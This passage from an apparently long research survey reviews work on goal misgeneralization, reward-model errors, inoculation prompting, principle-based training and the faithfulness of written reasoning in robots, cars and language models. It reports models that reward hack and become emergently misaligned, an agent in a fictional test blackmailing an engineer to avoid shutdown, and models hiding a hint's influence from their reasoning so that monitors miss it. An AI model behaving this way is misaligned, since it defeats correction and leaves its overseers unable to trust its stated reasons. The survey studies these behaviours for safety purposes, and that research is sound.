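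Later experiments mostly agree. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. A model trained mainly on photographs classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly. Adding other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and adding sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%. However varied the training styles were, CLIP did somewhat better than classifiers trained on labels. The group suggests that richer captions may explain this.

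Variety can also introduce a new confound. When the training mixture included sketches of some objects in the test's list of possible answers, accuracy on sketches of the other objects fell slightly, to 28.1%. Replacing those training sketches with sketches of objects outside the list raised accuracy to 36.9%. One explanation is that if all the sketches in training show cats, the model learns to associate sketches with cats and then misclassifies a sketch of a dog. Variety helps when it separates features the model might confuse, and a larger collection doesn't guarantee that.

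*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with DINO, a method that learns from images without text. Both were trained on the same 10 million images, with the same network design. DINO scored higher than CLIP on rebuilt versions of two standard tests (53.5% against 53.0%, and 86.0% against 82.8%), so language did not improve robustness. But CLIP was much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%).

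When grouping images, CLIP was also more sensitive to object type and to writing in the image, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and style. CLIP's tendency could help a robot that should choose objects by type instead of colour. But the rebuilt tests contain new photographs of the same general kind and don't deliberately reverse a confound, so they can't show what CLIP would do if type and colour had always gone together in its training data.

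### When an encoder supplies the reward

Misreading a word matters more when the model also decides what to reward. The usual method compares the vectors for an instruction and for what the agent has done, and rewards the agent when they are similar. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but lead to very different results. A similarity score can treat the two instructions as nearly the same.

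The group tested reward models on a Minecraft-like survival game, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a navigation task. They took matching pairs of instructions and behaviour and altered one side by negating the instruction, reversing the behaviour, swapping the order of two steps or removing one. The altered pairs no longer matched, but the reward models still gave them high scores. Agents often did worse with rewards from these models than with a reward for exploration alone.

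Rewarding wrong behaviour did more damage than failing to reward right behaviour. If an agent has to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, a premature reward for picking up the tool can make it stop there. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward with easy moves, such as heading in a particular direction, instead of harder ones that needed good timing. The proposed remedy gives a yes-or-no reward instead of a graded one and limits how much the agent learns from noisy signals. This improved learning in all three environments.

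Newer reward models judge from a video whether a robot followed its instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes with real robots, and none did well on every kind of task. Since most robot recordings show successes, the researchers created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot lifting a red cup becomes a failure when the instruction is to lift a blue one. Because the video is the same in both cases, a reward model can't score both correctly just by recognizing smooth, successful-looking movement.

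The group also trained two models on such examples. The smaller ranked first on the benchmark and the larger ranked fourth. The larger model improved a real robot's learning more than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but less than rewards from people did.

A stricter threshold can reduce false rewards. When asked for a plain yes or no, a model in *VLAW* (2026) overestimated how often a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 recordings. The threshold helps when the model is uncertain, but a confident "yes" would still pass if the model had mistaken the wrong object for the right one.

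*CriticHack* (2026) describes a failure that developers can miss when they check only whether a reward model scores successes above failures and whether the robot succeeds more often as training goes on, as they usually do. When a robot was trained with a reward model called Robometer, its success at opening a drawer rose by 10.2 points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object more often. Lee and colleagues' larger model had the same effect, even though it had been trained on mismatched instructions. The problem also appeared on a physical robot.

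For example, suppose a robot fumbles in 50 of 100 attempts, handles the wrong object in 10 and succeeds in 40. The reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the average is 0.47. The ranking is correct, but handling the wrong object still scores above average. Training that favours above-average attempts therefore replaces fumbles with both successes and wrong-object failures. The paper's more precise rule compares each outcome with the attempts it could replace, and developers can check it before training starts.

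The proposed repair edits the video to put the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back where they were, and the reward model then scores the attempt again. This way, a robot can't earn its score from what it did to the wrong object. The repair stopped training from increasing wrong-object failures on both tasks and on the physical robot, without any extra labels. However, it requires knowing which objects the instruction refers to and redrawing the scene without mistakes.

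### How an accurate description can hide a feature

Reward models make errors when they accept a description that doesn't fit. But even a description that is true of every training example may not reveal the feature that an agent relies on.

A label can pick out something different in a new setting if it covered two features at once in training. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) had an agent lift objects in a simulated house. A vision-language model described what the agent had lifted, based on the final image, and the agent then trained on these labels as instructions. A lifted banana fits both "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow". The model named the object or its colour depending on the question it was given. In the colour experiment, the researchers varied the colour of each object independently.

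Suppose every banana in training had been yellow and nothing else had been. The label "banana" would have been right every time, but the agent could have learned it as a word for yellow. If the agent were then shown a blue banana and a yellow book, and lifted the book when told to lift a banana, it would be using the word to refer to the colour.

Occasional wrong labels may do less harm than a confound like this. In the group's experiment with ten objects, only 54.7% of the labels contained the object's usual name. The agent still learned to lift the right object 64.4% of the time, up from 7.1%. With perfect labels, it succeeded 97.9% of the time. Mistakes that vary can partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but errors from a confound don't because they are the same in every example.

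An annotator also sometimes names only one of several causes that occur together. Suppose an annotator compares videos of a robot carrying coffee. In the videos they prefer, the robot moves slowly and keeps the cup level. In the others, it moves fast and tilts the cup. The annotator writes "because it moved slowly", which is true and probably part of the reason. But a method that makes the reward follow the stated reason may ignore the tilt.

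An experimenter can test this by comparing a slow movement with a tilted cup to a fast one with a level cup. If the annotator prefers the level cup but the reward model scores the slow movement higher, the explanation has kept the model from learning the more important cause. ReCouPLe's looser variant offers some protection, because it lets features outside the stated reason affect the reward.

A word can also be too coarse. Suppose a robot learns to "throw away the bottles" in rooms where every bottle is empty. The designers want it to remove rubbish, but "bottle" also applies to a full bottle of medicine. They could test for this problem by putting a full bottle beside an empty one. If the robot throws both away, it has followed its instruction correctly but done something the designers didn't want.

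More varied examples would fix the banana label, since a few blue bananas are enough to separate the object from its colour. They don't fix "bottle" if the labels stay the same, because the word applies to both full and empty bottles. A strict concept bottleneck with a single value for "bottle" would give its decision stage the same input in both cases, unless information about the contents leaked through. Someone has to add the word "empty" or give a reward that depends on whether the bottle is empty.

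## Does the wording of training prompts change what a language model learns to pursue?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on pairs of prompts and answers. These pairs can be consistent with more than one goal. Suppose every answer is a program with a security hole that the user didn't ask for. The model could learn to write insecure code whenever it programs, to do so only in reply to prompts like these, or to harm its users more generally. Providing insecure code is malicious when the user didn't ask for it but obedient when they did, so the wording of the prompts can affect which of these the model learns.

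### Insecure code with and without a reason

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. They asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of the answers were misaligned in ways that did not appear in the training answers. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the figure rose to 65% when the prompts contained cues from programming.

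As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Both datasets had the same answers, so the difference in behavior must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the educational reason explains the code, so there is no need to assume that the assistant means harm.

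The reason didn't remove the problem entirely, though. When Dubiński and colleagues put the open questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

This isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, because that term assumes a correct training signal and these training answers were bad. But the answers didn't require the model to praise Nazis. They left open how it should behave outside programming, and a few words in the prompts changed the outcome.

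### Asking for the trait that the model should not learn

If a reason in the prompt can stop a bad trait from spreading, developers can add such a prompt on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed this in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

1. Identify an unwanted trait in the training answers, such as replying in Spanish.
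2. Add a sentence that asks for the trait to the training prompts, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
3. Fine-tune the model on the same answers as before.
4. Leave the sentence out when testing or using the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems whose answers had all been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for neither, the model later showed both traits in reply to unrelated prompts. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later replied in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals, it later replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

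The group's explanation is that training changes a model less when the answers are less surprising. As in robot training, an answer the model gave probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits. If a model would reply to an English question in Spanish one time in a thousand, the choice of Spanish adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the loss. Training can reduce that loss by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the added sentence already raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, the choice adds only 0.07 bits, so training has little loss left to reduce. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

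Tan and colleagues also used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded to score well), and answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets normally cause emergent misalignment, and the sentence greatly reduced it in each case. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A placebo prompt, which stated only that the model writes code for users, did not reduce the misalignment.

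Two experiments by Wichers and colleagues come closer to goal misgeneralization, because their training answers were correct. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a correct score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores made it much more accurate in the test, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

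In the other experiment, users proposed solutions to maths problems and were always right, so the model learned to agree with them. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

The method probably can't solve the cube problem in its pure form. Spanish and capitals are separate parts of an answer, so a model can be told about one and still need to learn the other. But taking the large red cube is a single action. If the training prompt is "take the red cube", a robot that obeys already acts correctly and has nothing left to learn about size. The restaurant experiment avoided this problem because a model told that a review mentioned ambiance still had to learn the exact score.

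Developers also have to know the unwanted trait in advance. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a wording by measuring how strongly each candidate prompt produces the trait before training. In four comparisons, the correlation between this measure and how well the prompt worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

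### Reward hacking in production training

Both of those groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies fixed answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, using the company's production training setup. Models that learned to reward hack there also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by a relative 75–90%. Anthropic said it had started using the method to train Claude.

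Ordinary safety training did worse. It removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The Anthropic group also tried inoculation without reinforcement learning. They took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was fine, and fine-tuned a model on the result. Misalignment still appeared, especially in the agent tests. So the 75–90% figure may depend on the model making its own attempts while the prompt is in place.

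Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this with GPT-4.1. They trained it to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they then asked about other subjects with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

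Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. With the prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. But most of that drop may have another cause, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and deleted the reasoning before training.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

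Inoculated models can look safe in a standard test but give misaligned answers when the prompt changes. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. When they tested the model, 1.2% of its answers were misaligned without that prompt and 48.1% with it. Part of that increase comes from the model following an instruction to be malicious.

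Obedience can't explain why harmless prompts led to misaligned answers. After Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 in the same way against insecure code, it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another of the group's experiments, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. The group then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent. When the prompt was restored, these seven gave the name nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought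 the persona back.

Kwon and colleagues compared two ways to predict which prompts bring the trait back. Both measure how close a new prompt is to the training context, one by comparing the wording and the other by comparing the model's internal state just before it answers. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how often the trait returned.

| Model and suppressed trait | Internal state | Wording |
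|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, misaligned answers | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 14B, misaligned answers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 7B, capital letters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Qwen 14B, capital letters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Reading a prompt is therefore a poor way to judge whether it will act as a trigger. The internal measure is more accurate, but developers can use it only if they can inspect the model and already know the training context. The results are correlations, so they don't show that the internal state causes the trait to return.

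Moving the method to an earlier stage of training hasn't solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to an invented word. Test prompts that resembled the training prompt, such as one mentioning "quarantine mode", still raised misalignment even without the invented word. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt.

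### Less to learn, or a switch

These failures suggest that inoculation may not work the way Tan and colleagues propose. On their account, the prompt already explains the trait, so the model learns less of it as a general habit. The model may instead learn the trait in full but tie it to the prompt, which then triggers it. This difference matters a lot for misdirected goals, because in the second case the model still has the wrong goal after training.

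If the prompt works by explaining the trait, its meaning should matter. The placebo prompt and the prompts about shoe size failed, as this account predicts. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, though it hadn't before. A similar prompt for capitals, using the name Alice, had a weaker effect. The wanted trait should also survive when the prompt is removed, and in the Spanish experiment the model often still wrote in capitals.

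If the prompt acts only as a switch, any fixed text should work. Researchers who repeated and extended seven inoculation experiments found that unrelated sentences, such as one that cast the assistant as a chess player, sometimes suppressed misalignment too. The inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When the researchers reworded the prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase could act as a switch, the wanted trait usually recovered, but in most of the experiments the unwanted trait partly returned as well. In a separate experiment, a random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt. When its prompt was restored, the inoculated model was also more misaligned than a model trained on the same data without a prompt.

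Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary between experiments. Dubiński and colleagues describe fine-tuning as lowering the penalty by changing the model's behavior both in general and in contexts like those in training. Inoculation reduces the general change but can leave the context-specific one. Diluting bad data has a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25.0% of the time when asked to format its answers as code.

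One proposed improvement is to stop giving every training answer the same prompt. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that this leaves narrower triggers and preserves more of the wanted traits.

### Teaching principles and reasons

Besides using inoculation to name what a model shouldn't learn, developers can write down what it should learn and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

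The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations, which lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions to consider ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant in these examples still refused, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

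A third dataset was much less like the test. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as a set of refusals 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of alignment. This is good evidence that training on reasons can generalize to new situations better than training on examples of the right action alone.

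The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, which could have changed the advice as well as the reasons. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

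In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates two motives much more cleanly, using a task in which a model chooses a ship for each trading run. The model first trained on 190 million tokens of documents describing one of the motives, either following a charter of seven rules or maximizing profit. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they led to different choices.

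| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | all ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the written motive almost completely determined what the model pursued, as optimists about language predict. But 164 contrary examples were enough to overturn this result. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the failure. A written goal seems to act as a strong starting assumption that a little direct evidence can outweigh, whether or not that evidence points to the intended goal.

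After the contrary examples, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents helped less with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's rules and tested them on the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

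Another approach keeps the principles in the prompt and trains the model to reason about them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tested this with principles that hadn't appeared in training. The trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models that had only been prompted to reflect on the principles. They also did better in finance and medicine, which the training hadn't covered. This shows that models can learn a general skill of applying written principles, but not what they would pursue without those principles in the prompt.

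### When reward does the training

Most of these results come from models that copied examples. Baines and colleagues repeated the ship experiment with reinforcement learning, again using only cases where both motives led to the same choice. Documents about the charter had raised this model's rate of charter-following choices by 34 points over a control when it learned from copied examples. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and the model mostly chose profit. Choosing the cheapest ship may be easier to discover by trial and error than checking seven rules.

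Before reward training, a version that reasoned in writing followed the charter somewhat more often, and the training slightly reduced that advantage. This version sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the original CoinRun problem, because the reward was correct in every training case but did not indicate which motive mattered.

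Kutasov and colleagues had a better result, in which the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of rewarding a model for violating its principles. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that forbade causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps of this reward training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reward training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. A model whose constitution left out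 the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay.

One version of the constitution gave no reason for its rules, another said they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from a broader value. The choice of version made little difference to how well the models kept to the rules after further training against them. Earlier work by Li and colleagues (2026) found that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them, but that study didn't train against the rules afterwards. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the constitution-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

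The constitution training kept some of its effect after the models were rewarded for hacking coding tasks. They hacked new coding tasks too, but they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training.

All these methods rely on a model that already understands the words, so a prompt such as "You always run to the right" would mean nothing to a CoinRun agent that starts with random weights.

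## Do the goals and reasons an agent writes down govern what it does?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument requires an agent's written goal to control what it plans. Yet in the ship experiment, a model sometimes quoted its charter and then chose the profitable ship. When an agent writes before it acts, researchers can study how often its actions conflict with what it wrote. They can compare the two, or change the text and see whether the action changes too.

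### Agents that write before acting

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to imitate thoughts as well as actions. They used the hardest level of BabyAI, a maze of nine rooms with locked doors and missions that can combine several tasks. A hand-coded solver supplied a million demonstrations, and a set of rules translated the solver's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". At each step, one part of the agent writes a thought, and another chooses an action based on that thought, the mission and what the agent has seen.

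This agent learned faster than one that imitated only actions, and its lead grew as the missions became longer or more complex than those in training. An agent with nearly the same design but no thoughts to imitate also did worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's, it completed nearly every mission, even the hardest. So most of its failures had come from bad plans, and the part of the agent that chooses actions could follow good ones.

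The thoughts also gave warning, because the agent nearly always stated an action, such as picking something up, before taking it. Hu and Clune added a program that halted the agent when a thought mentioned a forbidden action. This almost eliminated the forbidden behaviour, even when the rule was against picking up the object the mission required.

These new missions were harder than the training missions, but Hu and Clune didn't report a test in which the agent's thought and its mission specified different goals. The solver's thoughts also always agreed with its mission and its actions, apart from some deliberate noise. The results therefore don't show whether the agent would follow its thought or its mission if the two conflicted.

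*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a real robot arm. Chain-of-thought is text in which a model reasons before it answers. In the embodied version, the robot writes down the task, a plan, the current step and the next direction of movement, then the positions of its gripper and the objects in the image. Other AI models wrote the training text afterwards from recorded demonstrations, so it describes what a person did and why they might have done it.

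From the usual camera angle, the robot succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% for the same model trained without reasoning. From a new angle, the rates were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task reached 48% from both angles. Writing about positions and movements therefore accounted for most of the gain at the usual angle and about half of it at the new one.

People could also use the text to correct the robot. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match. Success rose from 32% to 80%. In another case, the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and the text showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. But Zawalski and colleagues warn that such a robot could still write one plan and carry out another.

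### Writing while acting or having learned to write

Written reasoning might help because the robot uses it, or because learning to produce it improves the robot's internal features. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, separated these explanations. They trained a robot policy on reasoning followed by actions, but left the reasoning out of some examples. The policy could then act with or without writing out its reasoning first.

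On 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for one that always wrote its reasoning. Training another policy first to write its reasoning and then to act without it raised success by 5.4 points over ordinary training. Adding meaningless tokens to give the model more computation lowered success by 3.8 points. So most of the benefit in these tasks came from learning to produce meaningful text, which the robot no longer needed when it acted.

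On a real robot with more varied tasks, however, the policy did better when it wrote its reasoning. Without the text, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the model had memorized what the reasoning would have contained.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also concludes that written reasoning helps mainly by shaping what a robot learns, and that longer or more explicit text isn't better in itself. This is good for performance but weakens the safety argument, because if a robot acts equally well without its written plan, the plan a person reads may not be needed to produce the robot's actions.

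### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

Reinforcement learning may make an agent's written reasoning affect its actions more. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained a robot policy to imitate reasoning and actions, then rewarded it for completing tasks. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. To test the policy, they changed how the simulated arm's joints could move.

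After imitation alone, the change lowered success by 32.0 points, about as much as the 31.6 points lost by a different model that wrote no reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the loss was 24.4 points, and hiding the reasoning from the policy increased it to 27.7. The text therefore accounted for 3.3 of the 7.6 points by which reinforcement learning reduced the loss in this test.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this model's reasoning and its instruction name different objects. They used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the robot can't work out its task from the image alone. They replaced each object name with another, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this change in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition.

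| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered | 76.5% |
| Altered | Written by the robot from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was altered, supplying the correct reasoning raised the robot's success rate by 47.8 points, with gains in all ten tasks. Only the reasoning still named the original goal, so the robot must have used it. But success remained 38 points below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points the researchers had predicted. When only the reasoning was altered, the robot still succeeded in about three-quarters of episodes. The robot evidently used both the instruction and the reasoning, and neither fully determined what it did.

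Anyone who can edit the robot's written reasoning can misdirect the robot as well as correct it. In two failures that Trinh and colleagues inspected, the robot handled the object named in the altered reasoning. Altering the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points in an earlier run of the ten shared-scene tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other LIBERO tasks. As with instructions, the text mattered most when the robot couldn't infer the task from the scene.

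The relative influence of the reasoning and the instruction differs in other models. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a robot model called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

Making a robot depend on its reasoning can also lower its performance. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect text. Its score for navigation decisions, which combines how many it got right with how many it missed, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In both driving and robot manipulation, models they trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better than models that reasoned first and models that wrote nothing.

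An explanation written after the decision can't have influenced it, so editing that explanation can't correct the action. Developers who want the best performance may therefore choose the design that gives people the least control through text. Explaining before the decision and explaining after it also require different training, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of order.

### When accurate text has little effect

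Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the car's planned path and whether it describes that path correctly. They changed the decision in the text, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. To exclude the effect of rewording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They then compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

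The table covers three models on the same set of driving scenes. The middle column gives the range across three ways of changing the decision.

| Model | Effect of changing the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Planned paths that matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 1–10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2–15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14–19% | 71 of 155 |

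AutoVLA usually described its direction correctly, but changing the description had little effect on the path. Deleting the text moved the path more than changing its meaning did, so the model seems to need some text there but not to depend much on its content. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to changes in meaning, but its stated direction was no more accurate than chance.

Some of those mismatches may come from the measure, which compares the stated direction with the side where the path ends. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end on either side. Even so, the results show why one test can't replace the other. Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning and Alpamayo-R1 had not, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that such training makes text affect action, but the training didn't make the stated direction more accurate.

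Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera images. If the model had written that the car was avoiding a truck, for example, they removed the truck and ran the model again. In its new reasoning, the model never treated the missing object as present, but the new path didn't always follow that reasoning. So a model can correctly update its description of the scene without acting on that description.

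One response is to train for a closer match. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy decides. They trained a critic to score whether a driving model's reasoning fits the scene and whether each step follows from the last, then used the scores as a reward. In artificial scenes with rare events, the resulting policy responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model. This gain is useful, but reasoning can fit the scene and be coherent without causing the action.

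### Planting a hint in a language model's question

Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons an agent states are the ones that produced its action. Researchers often test it in language models by supplying a reason. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

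Suppose a model answers 400 questions with four options each, and its first answer is never the one the hint will suggest. After the hint is added, it switches to the suggested answer in 120 cases and to one of the two remaining options in 40. Those 40 switches average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 120 would probably have happened by chance, and the hint caused about 100. If the reasoning mentions using the hint in 30 cases, the model disclosed the hint's influence about 30% of the time.

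In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one set-up, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. Every example then fitted both "give the right answer" and "choose A", just as reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand end of the level. When the right answer to a new question was not A, the models often chose A anyway and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the tests, some of which suggested an answer to the model instead, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or suggestion that had influenced the answer.

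Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning was still unreliable. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rewarding correct answers to hard problems made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

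The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Anyone who read only that reasoning would usually have missed what the models had learned to pursue.

A model that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily concealing it. It may not have represented the hint as a reason, or may have left it out as people leave out minor influences. The test also covers only influences that the experimenter thought to plant.

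Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) argues that the important steps must then appear in the text. In its experiments, when a wrong step was inserted, the model's final answer followed from that step. But choosing a red cube over a blue one takes very little computation, so an agent that needs to write out how to reach a cube may still choose between the two without writing anything.

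Oversight that works today may stop working as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to describe how people oversee AI systems now, how well that oversight would work on more capable models, and how it could degrade.

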